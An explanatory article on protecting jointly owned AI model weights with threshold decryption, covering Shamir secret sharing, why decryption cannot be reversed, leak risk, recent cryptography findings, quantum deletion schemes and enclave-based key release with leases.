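# Irreversibility of Threshold Decryption of Shared AI Model Weights

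## Model weights, shared keys and why states might want both

Threshold decryption of AI model weights is a proposed safeguard for models that several states build or own together. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the right hardware can run the model. Under the proposal, a joint project would keep the weights encrypted and divide the key among its members, so that only an agreed number of them acting together could unlock the model. The cryptography behind this is old and well understood. But once the members have decrypted the weights, anyone holding the file can copy it without limit, and the members can't undo this with a later vote. Researchers therefore also study ways for a state to use a model without seeing its weights, through protected hardware or more computationally demanding cryptography. These methods differ greatly in the resources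 they require and the information they leak.

### What weights are

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers design the calculation, which they call the architecture, and training then adjusts the weights until the output is useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

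To answer a question, the model works through it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and further matrix multiplications transform the result. The weights are the entries of those matrices. After the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary; the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 trips through the stack. (The machine stores some intermediate results, so it does not have to work through the earlier text afresh each time.)

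The weights stay the same throughout the loop, and no step needs the company that trained the model. Anyone with the plaintext (unencrypted) weights, a description of the architecture and enough chips can run the model without the maker's knowledge. Free programs such as vLLM can load standard weight files and run the model. Security specialists therefore treat the weights as an asset to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth.

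Comparing the overhead of different protections requires a fixed example. The one used here is a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights of one byte each, 100 layers and a width of 16,384, chosen for easy arithmetic at a plausible scale. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Most of the weights are therefore unused for any one token, but the machine has to keep all of them available because the next token may need different ones. The weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Spread evenly, they come to about 10 billion per layer, or some 37 matrices of 16,384 by 16,384. Each layer passes only 16,384 numbers per token to the next.

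### Encryption and secret sharing

Encryption scrambles a file using a key, commonly a random number 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Anyone with the key can recover the original file exactly, and the scrambled file is useless to anyone else. Encrypting the weights therefore means guarding 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, which is easier, but somebody still has to hold the key.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses the problem of protecting an encryption key. It notes that encrypting the key under another key only creates a second key to protect. A single well-guarded copy can be lost in one accident, while several copies give thieves and traitors more chances to get one. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With physical locks, this takes at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas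 Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number.

His method divides a secret into n shares in such a way that any k of them recover it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing at all. The number k is the quorum. For a quorum of two the method needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are its heights at the next three points:

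- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The first two holders can now combine their shares. The line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, so its slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. These two holders can also double the first share and subtract the second, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

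The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on, with exactly one matching slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the dealer drew the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. This is stronger than ordinary encryption, where an attacker with unlimited computing power could in principle try every key. Trying every slope here would produce all eleven secrets, with no way to tell which is correct.

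For a quorum of six, the dealer uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line with one. For a real key, the dealer also replaces the prime 11 with a prime larger than the key. Each share is still no bigger than the secret. Shamir had in mind groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and he noted that k and n can be chosen so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

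When a holder leaves the group, the dealer can issue fresh shares of the same secret that do not combine with the old ones. But enough old shares together can still recover the secret. As Shamir put it, a departing member's share disappears only when that member makes it inaccessible even to himself.

### Threshold decryption and the two layers

Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" describes a company whose cheques need approval from three executives. Each inserts a card holding a share of the signing key, and a device rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and destroys the key. The whole key is therefore briefly in one machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep it.

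With threshold decryption, no one has to assemble the key. Each member uses its own share to compute a partial result, and the partial results combine into the decrypted message. The toy numbers can show this with a version of ElGamal, a standard public-key encryption scheme. The group's private key is 7, the first two members' shares are 10 and 2, and the encryption uses arithmetic modulo 23. The starting number is 2. Its powers modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so shares modulo 11 work. The group publishes 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13, as its public key.

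To lock the message 4, a sender picks a random number, say 3, and computes the mask, 13³, which leaves 12 modulo 23. The locked message is two numbers: 2³ = 8, and 4 × 12 = 48, which leaves 2. Anyone who knew the private key, 7, could compute the mask directly as 8⁷. Instead, the first member computes 8¹⁰, which leaves 3, and the second computes 8², which leaves 18. The shortcut above was twice the first share minus the second, which for exponents means squaring the first result and dividing by the second. This gives 9 ÷ 18, or one half, which modulo 23 is 12, because 2 × 12 leaves 1. Dividing 2 by this mask gives back the message, 4, without anyone having computed the private key. With numbers this small, an onlooker could work out the shares from the 3 and the 18, but with numbers of several hundred digits, no known method does so in practice on a conventional computer.

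The members can create the private key jointly, so that no dealer ever holds it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) lists this step, called distributed key generation, among the methods on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants submissions. The techniques go back to the 1990s, but standardisation is at an early stage, and NIST was still hearing preview talks from prospective submitters in October 2026.

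Such a procedure would be impractical for a terabyte of data. Bulk encryption relies on fast symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual one, AES, works in blocks of 16 bytes, so the illustrative model has 62.5 billion blocks. Brandão and Peralta describe symmetric operations as "threshold-unfriendly". For AES computed jointly by several parties, they ask submitters to benchmark a single block and suggest perhaps 256 as a larger test.

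The usual arrangement has two layers. Ordinary software generates a random symmetric key, here called the file key, and encrypts the weights with it. It then encrypts the file key under the group's public key. When a quorum agrees to open the model, its members jointly decrypt the 32-byte file key, and an ordinary computer uses it to decrypt the terabyte of weights at full speed.

Existing software separates the large ciphertext from the small key. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a file format that encrypts each weight matrix under its own random key and then encrypts those keys under a master key. The file can sit on a public website, and a user with the master key needs only a Python environment to run the model. A more recent design, *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026), spreads the encrypted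 model over a decentralised storage network while the publisher keeps the key. In both, a single party guards the key, or several parties each hold all of it. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key server and treat its protection as out of scope. A threshold scheme among states would provide that protection.

Nobody ever assembles the group's private key in a threshold scheme, but decryption still produces the file key in one piece. That key opens every copy of the encrypted file, wherever the copy is. NIST's call allows for schemes whose output stays divided into shares, but an ordinary computer cannot use divided output to unlock anything.

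### The Forethought proposal

The best-known suggestion to apply this to a jointly owned model appears in a few lines of a longer plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for the research organisation Forethought, which published it in January 2026. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium through which states jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

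The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. If "technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and two thirds of the members, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decryption. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Kill switches in the data centres, which the leadership of every founding member could use, have the same purpose.

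MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he names Shamir's method as one way to divide the weights, concedes that the United States might well not accept the kill switches, and says he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing. The draft treaty at the end has no clause on keys. The note is a sketch rather than a finished design, but some of its gaps matter.

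One problem is that the votes and the keys don't match. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions, including releasing weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members, so the United States could veto them. But the decryption rule counts only founding members, and six of the other eight could meet it without the United States. One remedy, from Shamir's paper, is to give some holders more than one share. If the United States held four shares and the others one each, with nine needed to decrypt, the United States could open the model with any five others, while the other eight together would be one share short.

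A more serious gap is that sharing the key does not protect weights that already exist in plaintext. The project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a company that trains a model on ordinary machines has the plaintext weights from the start. It would have to delete every readable copy for the shared key to protect the model. An ordinary data centre also needs readable weights for as long as the model is answering questions, because its chips multiply by them. The scheme should guard against the US government seizing the weights, but if the members unlock the model for use in American data centres and the government then takes those data centres over, it gets the weights as well.

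### Seizure and access

States might want a divided key for two reasons. The Forethought note is mostly about the first, which is to prevent any one state from seizing the model. Such a seizure is plausible. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. She noted that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. It is contested whether the act extends that far in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

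The second reason is assured access. States that have been promised use of the model worry that the supplier will not keep its promise. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of world AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, against 15 for China and 5 for the European Union. They argue that if a mid-sized state builds its economy on foreign models, the supplier can threaten to degrade the service or cut it off, but if the state holds back, it falls behind. Access to a leading model did stop in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized states to build a model together, with guaranteed access for members, but leave open whether members would license it, use it through a central body or release it to everyone.

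Some states would probably ask for more than the ability to use the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led project among allies and says that participating states and companies may want the trained weights themselves. It adds that running the model in several countries would improve efficiency and response time.

A key share protects a state against seizure of the model much better than it secures the state's own access. It gives its holder a say in whether the weights are decrypted, but not a copy of them. In a six-of-nine scheme, for example, South Korea could not decrypt the weights without five partners, and any four members could block the other five. With a quorum of three, a state would need only two partners to gain access, but any three colluding members could seize the model. The surest access is a plaintext copy in the state's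 own data centre, which no other member could veto, but a project that hands out such copies gives up its protection against seizure.

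## Why a decryption cannot be undone

Suppose the nine founding members in the Forethought plan hold shares of the key to the illustrative one-terabyte model, with a quorum of six, and agree to run the model for one year in a shared data centre. Their vote has no cryptographic effect. They can attach conditions to it, such as the one-year limit, but decryption depends only on how many shares they supply.

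Each of the six consenting members computes a partial result and sends it to one machine, which combines the six into the file key. Anyone else who collected all six could also produce the key, so the members would normally encrypt their results for that machine.

AES then decrypts the terabyte in 200 seconds at 5 gigabytes a second, a speed that a few processor cores can manage, and leaves a plaintext file. To answer questions, the data centre copies the file into the memory of its AI chips. A second group of chips serving more users needs another copy, and the backup system makes one more. All of this happens in normal operation, without anyone breaking the agreement.

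Copying the file out of the building is just as easy. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would extend this to about nine days, which might give guards time to notice a thief on the network. The cap would not stop the state that controls the building from carrying out a disk. Anyone who already has the encrypted file needs only the file key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper at 64 hexadecimal characters.

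The group's private key stays divided throughout, so it remains safe to use for other files, but this doesn't protect weights that have already been decrypted. In the toy example of threshold decryption, everyone who saw the result knows that the message was 4, and no operation on the shares can change that. The same is true when the message is a terabyte of model weights.

The members therefore control only what they have not yet decrypted, such as a later version of the model. Six of them can decrypt the model, but undoing this would require everyone with a copy to give it up.

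Companies that publish their weights face the same problem on a larger scale. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that models released this way come with "no undo button". It also says that licence terms are hard to enforce, and cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A joint project would be better placed than Meta because it would know which governments had received the file and could pressure them, but it would still have to find out whether they had complied.

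### Refreshing the shares and changing the keys

One response to a suspected theft is to replace everyone's shares. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues described how to do this without a dealer in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). The toy numbers from Shamir's scheme show the idea. The secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3x, and the three members held 10, 2 and 5. To refresh these shares, the members choose a random line that passes through zero, say 4x, and each adds the height of that line at its own point, modulo 11:

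- the first member adds 4 to 10 and gets 3
- the second adds 8 to 2 and gets 10
- the third adds 1 to 5 and gets 6

In the real protocol, every member contributes a random line, so nobody knows their sum. The first two members can recover the secret as before, by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. A thief who stole the first share before the refresh and the second after it would compute 20 − 10 = 10, which is wrong.

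This defends well against someone who collects shares slowly, provided the members erase their old shares. But the method depends on keeping the secret the same, so the private key is still 7 and still unlocks the same file key. A plaintext copy of the weights works as well as before.

The members could also replace the keys by generating a new private key and a new file key and encrypting the weights again, which takes a few more minutes. Anyone who steals the new ciphertext then needs the new file key. But the old file key still decrypts old copies of the ciphertext, and a plaintext copy needs no key. Re-encryption helps if the file key has leaked but the project still controls every copy of the old ciphertext and can destroy them all. A project that has sent the ciphertext to nine capitals does not control every copy.

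Further training cannot undo a decryption either. The project can encrypt an improved model under a new key, and the old model will lose some of its value by comparison, but the decrypted copy will still run as well as before.

### Deletion, erasure proofs and fingerprints

The members could instead promise to delete the weights when the year ends. Even an honest state might fail to delete every copy, because data centres leave copies of files in backups, caches and broken disks awaiting disposal. A dishonest state would need to keep only one portable disk, and inspectors who didn't find one would have little evidence that none existed.

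Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) proposes a way to prove that a particular piece of memory in a small embedded device no longer holds a file. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device must return the data or a short checksum that depends on all of it. Random data does not compress, so a device that answers correctly had no room left for anything else.

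The method would be practical for AI servers. Filling 2 terabytes of chip memory over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes. However, the proof covers only the memory the verifier filled, and it doesn't hold if the device gets outside help during the test. An operator could spend 13 minutes moving the weights to another machine beforehand and load them back afterwards. The verifier would have to fill every storage device in the country, including any it doesn't know about, to show that a state has no copy left.

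Fingerprinting aims only to identify whose copy it was if one turns up in public. The project makes tiny changes to the weights in each state's copy, following a secret pattern unique to that state. Four bits are enough to tell nine states apart, so the project can repeat the pattern many times over billions of weights.

States can collude against fingerprinting by comparing their copies and scrambling the places where the copies differ. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998), constructed codes that still identify at least one colluder, with a small chance of error, if the coalition is no larger than the designer planned for. Their proof assumes that colluders cannot alter a mark where their copies agree. This assumption is doubtful for model weights, because someone who rounds every weight to fewer bits, or trains the model a little further, damages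 marks everywhere and still has a working model.

Even a fingerprint that survives shows which state's copy leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, since a foreign intelligence service may have stolen the file from that state. The prospect of exposure could still deter some governments from passing the weights on. But a fingerprint won't bring back a leaked file or reveal a copy that a state secretly keeps and runs for itself.

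### The chance of a leak

Every extra holder of plaintext weights is another place from which they can leak. Suppose each of nine holders has a 5 per cent chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all nine get through a year without one is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is 37 per cent. Over three years it is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 per cent. The 5 per cent is an illustration rather than an estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

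| Yearly risk per holder | At least one leak in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| 5% | 37% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% | 99% |

To keep the chance of a leak over three years below 10 per cent, each holder would have to cut its own risk to about 0.4 per cent a year. Having fewer holders also lowers the risk. With three holders instead of nine, each at 5 per cent a year, the chance of a leak takes three years to reach 37 per cent.

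The independence assumption is unrealistic and can cause errors in both directions. The nine states would probably run similar software on similar chips, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. For a given risk per holder, this lowers the chance that at least one leaks. In the extreme case, where either all nine leak or none does, the chance is the same as for a single holder, 5 per cent in one year and 14 per cent in three. But a fixed yearly risk poorly describes a determined attacker, who will look for the weakest of the nine and try the next one if the first attempt fails. An international crisis could also raise the risk everywhere in the same month. An estimate based on a few quiet years would probably be too low.

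These numbers refer to outsiders getting the weights. A member that the others want to cut off already has them, so the chance that it can keep using the model is close to 100 per cent unless it chooses to comply.

### Ciphertext that is already out of reach

A project can lose control of a model without voting to decrypt it. For example, it might send every member the encrypted file in advance so that no host state can withhold it. The project can't recall those copies either, and they are safe only as long as the encryption holds. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, says officials take this seriously because some of the data could still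 do damage in a decade.

The risk became harder to dismiss on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both are bringing forward their move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

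The statement does not name any algorithm or specify the resources an attack would need, including whether it would need a quantum computer. The companies are also withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US government offices had been almost as vague, saying that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

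The available hints point to public-key cryptography. In its technical advisory, the NSA asks operators to check their systems for certain algorithms, all of which are public-key methods. From the list, Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. (Elliptic-curve schemes replace multiplication modulo a prime with an operation on the points of a curve, which allows shorter keys.) Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already called for larger curves and long RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken. None of this confirms a break, but a project choosing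 how to encrypt a file for many years should take it into account. ElGamal also works on elliptic curves, and a threshold scheme could easily use a 256-bit curve.

This layer is also more worrying in general because a public-key scheme has to publish a number from which the private key can be calculated. The scheme is safe only because the calculation takes too long to finish. In the toy example, the group published 13. Anyone who can work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23 gets the private key, 7, and can then unlock the message without any shares or votes. With numbers as large as those used in practice, no one has publicly shown that an ordinary computer can do this, but a large quantum computer could, and so could anyone with a good enough mathematical shortcut.

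A symmetric cipher such as AES has no such public number. The general attack on a 256-bit key is to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, and a quantum computer would reduce this only to around 2¹²⁸ steps. Researchers have found better attacks on AES itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one, devised by an AI model, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind. But it works on a weakened AES-128 with 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of its own choosing. The encrypted terabyte contains about 2³⁶ blocks, none of them chosen by the attacker, and AES-256 has 14 rounds. That margin is comfortable, although nobody has proved that AES is secure.

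Shamir's shares don't have this weakness, because a group smaller than the quorum has no information about the secret, however good its mathematics. For ciphertext that has to stay secure for a long time, the project could divide the file key itself by Shamir's method and drop the public-key layer, since threshold decryption releases the file key in one piece anyway. Couriers would have to deliver the shares, because an eavesdropper could record anything sent under a vulnerable cipher and decrypt it later. The members would also need new shares for every file, and would have to trust the machine that created them.

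Alternatively, the project could lock the file key under a post-quantum scheme such as NIST's ML-KEM, which is based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems on 30 November 2026. According to the December statement, the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this attack. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the improvement appears only at sizes much larger than the standards use.

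CIRG still expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. A joint project can combine schemes by encrypting the file key so that an attacker has to break two of them. Quick replacement works for a website, which can use a new scheme for every later connection, but for distributed weights it protects only files encrypted after the switch. The copies already in nine capitals stay encrypted under the old scheme, and anyone who learns to break it can decrypt them without six votes.

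### The quantum exception

All these remedies fail because anyone can copy ordinary data perfectly. But no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and measuring such a state generally disturbs it. Cryptographers have used these facts to design programs that users can't copy and ciphertexts that users can prove they have deleted.

In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009), Scott Aaronson asked whether a software maker could supply a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run but not copy. This is impossible for any program that the buyer can reconstruct from its inputs and outputs, because the buyer can write a new one. For all other programs, Aaronson proved that copy-protection is possible if everyone has access to a certain idealised black box. The proof shows that quantum mechanics doesn't rule the idea out, but it doesn't show how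 to build the box.

Ananth and La Placa studied a weaker goal in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021). The user receives a program as a quantum state, runs it and later returns it. The owner checks the returned state, and if the check succeeds, the user cannot have kept a version that runs under the approved procedure. This is very close to what a supplier of AI models would want. Under cryptographic assumptions, Ananth and La Placa constructed such leases for a narrow class of programs that output zero on almost every input, as a password checker does. They also proved, again under assumptions, that no method can lease certain programs in this way, even though users can't reconstruct those programs from their outputs.

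Broadbent and Islam, in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020), studied ciphertexts rather than programs. In their scheme, the sender encodes an ordinary message in a string of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Each qubit carries a bit in one of two ways, and only the key reveals which. Reading a qubit the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. Recovering the message requires the bits encoded the first way, while those encoded the second way serve as a check. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit the second way, which destroys the bits needed to recover it and gives correct values for the check bits. The recipient then sends the results to the sender as a certificate. Broadbent and Islam proved that a recipient whose certificate passes can learn essentially nothing about the message afterwards, even with the key and unlimited computing power.

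The guarantee of certified deletion holds only if the recipient deletes the ciphertext before getting the key. A recipient with the key can read the message, write it down and still produce a valid certificate, because the key shows which qubits the sender will check. So certified deletion could in principle help with distributed ciphertext, but not with plaintext weights. A project could put just the 32-byte file key into quantum form and encrypt the terabyte of weights conventionally. A state that left the project could then prove that it had given up its encrypted copy of the file key. This would require hundreds or thousands of qubits to stay intact for years, which is far beyond present quantum memories.

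None of these methods can protect the model while it runs on ordinary chips, which multiply numbers stored in memory as ordinary bits. The no-cloning theorem does not apply to ordinary bits. Keeping the weights in a protected quantum state during use would mean running the whole trillion-weight calculation on a quantum computer. Even then, the known leases would not cover a language model, because it gives a useful output for almost any input. Others can also train a second model to imitate the original from its answers. The more accurate the imitation, the closer the original comes to the kind of program that Aaronson showed to be impossible to protect.

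## Releasing the key only to verified hardware, and what it costs

The members could let a host state run the model without giving it a readable copy. Some processors can set aside an area of memory, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. If the members release the file key only into an enclave, the plaintext weights exist only there, and the members can arrange for them to be erased when permission expires. This works only if the chip maker's hardware resists attack, including physical attack by a state.

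### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose South Korea hosts the illustrative one-terabyte model for the nine founding members. The project encrypts the weights and sends the ciphertext to the Korean data centre, which can store and copy it freely. The project also sends the program that will load and run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by a security company and an AI developer, recommends that this program be general-purpose and have no built-in secrets, because the host can reverse-engineer it.

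The Korean operator starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, which is an enclave big enough for a whole operating system. As the software loads, the processor computes hashes of it, which are short numbers that change completely if anyone alters even one bit. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. The graphics processing units (GPUs), which do nearly all of the model's arithmetic, start in a matching protected mode and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor.

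So far the other states have only South Korea's word that this has happened. Attestation gives them signed evidence from the hardware. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. On the Intel processor, a separate enclave signs the hashes with a key that Intel has certified. The GPU creates a signing key when it boots and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip. A verifier follows these certificates back to Intel and NVIDIA, checks that neither company has revoked them, and compares the reported hashes with the expected ones.

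A dishonest host might record a valid report and replay it later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the signed report must include. The host might also pass on a genuine report from an honest machine and try to intercept the key that comes back. The enclave therefore creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its report. The verifier encrypts the file key under that public key, so only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt it.

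In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state. If the evidence passes, the enclave receives the file key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs. Users then send questions and receive answers over an encrypted connection.

At shutdown, the program erases the file key and the weights, the processor discards its memory key, and the GPUs clear their memory as they reset. South Korea still has the terabyte of encrypted weights, but it needs a new key release to run the model again.

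### Six approvals instead of one key server

Commercial designs usually keep the file key in a single key-management service, so whoever controls that service decides who can run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. The supplier's cloud account is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can gain access to the key by editing a policy. The supplier can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but then it has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly. Running the service inside an enclave keeps the key in protected memory throughout, but some enclaves have no permanent storage for it.

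A quorum can replace the service with few changes to the procedure. Each of the nine states runs its own verifier at home and sends its own nonce. The enclave hashes the nonces together with its public key and includes the result in its attestation. Each state that approves encrypts its partial decryption for the enclave, which combines six partial decryptions into the file key. South Korea's network carries the partial decryptions, but South Korea can't read them, so the whole file key exists only inside the enclave.

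The states also have to agree on which program to approve. If the supplier builds it alone, the others can't tell whether it secretly records their questions, and if the host builds it, the program might export the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend showing the source code to every party and using a reproducible build, which gives the same program whoever compiles it. Each of the nine states can then compile the program and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation.

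A matching hash doesn't show that the program is safe. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) points out, a program with an approved export function can still export the weights after attestation. At least six states therefore need people who can review the code, and because every software update changes the hash, each update needs another review.

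Asking six governments to approve every server restart would be slow in a large data centre. The quorum could instead release the key to one small enclave in the Korean data centre, and that enclave would check the other servers and pass the key on. ENCLAVEX has a similar service that runs in its own enclave and gives keys only to approved applications.

Schambach and colleagues tie the key to the application because an administrator of Kubernetes, common server-management software, can otherwise open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. If a local service released the key, Korean servers could restart without contacting anyone, so the service's own permission to release it would need to expire.

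### Leases

If its permission doesn't expire, an enclave that has received the key can run the model until someone switches it off. Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, makes permission temporary. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the enclave must renew its permission at set intervals or stop answering and wipe its key.

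For the joint project, six states could sign a renewal every week. If four refuse, the model stops within seven days, even if South Korea wants to keep it running, because the states checked the hash of the program that enforces the deadline. South Korea can cut the network connection, but that only stops the next renewal from arriving. Renewals need signatures, not decryption, so the states can keep their key shares offline between starts.

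The program must erase the weights as well as the key, since the weights are already decrypted in GPU memory. Siddique warns that a Python program switching to an expired state does not prove that it has erased anything from memory. The enclave also needs a trustworthy clock, because the host could slow an ordinary one to stretch a week into a month. Alternatively, the limit could be a number of tokens, such as 10 billion, because the enclave can count its own output.

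Short leases allow faster revocation, but they turn brief network failures into outages. A quorum reduces this risk. If each state's service is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a single key server would miss one renewal in a hundred. Four or more of the nine services would be unavailable at the same time about once in 800,000 renewals. But a broken cable in South Korea could cut the enclave off from all nine, so it should request each renewal well before the current lease expires.

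Leases make future use revocable, which none of the members' options could do once a plaintext file existed. However, they also mean the recipient can be cut off. Leases work only while the enclave's secrets stay protected. If South Korea extracts the file key even once, it can decrypt the terabyte on its own disks and ignore every later lease deadline.

### Existing systems

Companies have built most of the parts, but for a supplier and its customers rather than for nine states. In 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture, or template, for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. The supplier controls the weights, while the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system logs. The example implementation uses software from Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, and Fortanix, a security company.

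NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* states that a compliant system must withhold the key if the evidence doesn't match, and must log key releases without recording weights or conversations. The supplier loads its keys into an on-premises key service. A joint project would instead keep the key shares in the members' capitals, out of the host's physical reach.

Weight Custody Manifest is closer to what states would need because the supplier and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the release policy. In a demonstration for his article, Siddique submitted an approved software hash and an altered one, and the key service released a key only for the approved hash. The demonstration used simulated attestations and a placeholder key.

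Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public tests skip GPU verification and use simulated certificates, so they show only that the program follows its own rules, and a supplier would still have to test the hardware. The standard is a developer preview, and it provides for two signatures on the policy rather than a six-of-nine vote on each release.

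Some closed models run on customers' premises. Google began offering Gemini this way in 2025, on NVIDIA servers that support confidential computing. Other products use the same technology mainly to protect customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service in which neither the AI company Cohere nor the cloud provider is supposed to see a customer's questions. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that outsiders can audit it. A joint project would also need to publish its software, but the audit would check that the software doesn't leak the weights.

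### The measured cost

Protection slows models only slightly if engineers configure the software well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, on the same server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, protection reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight.

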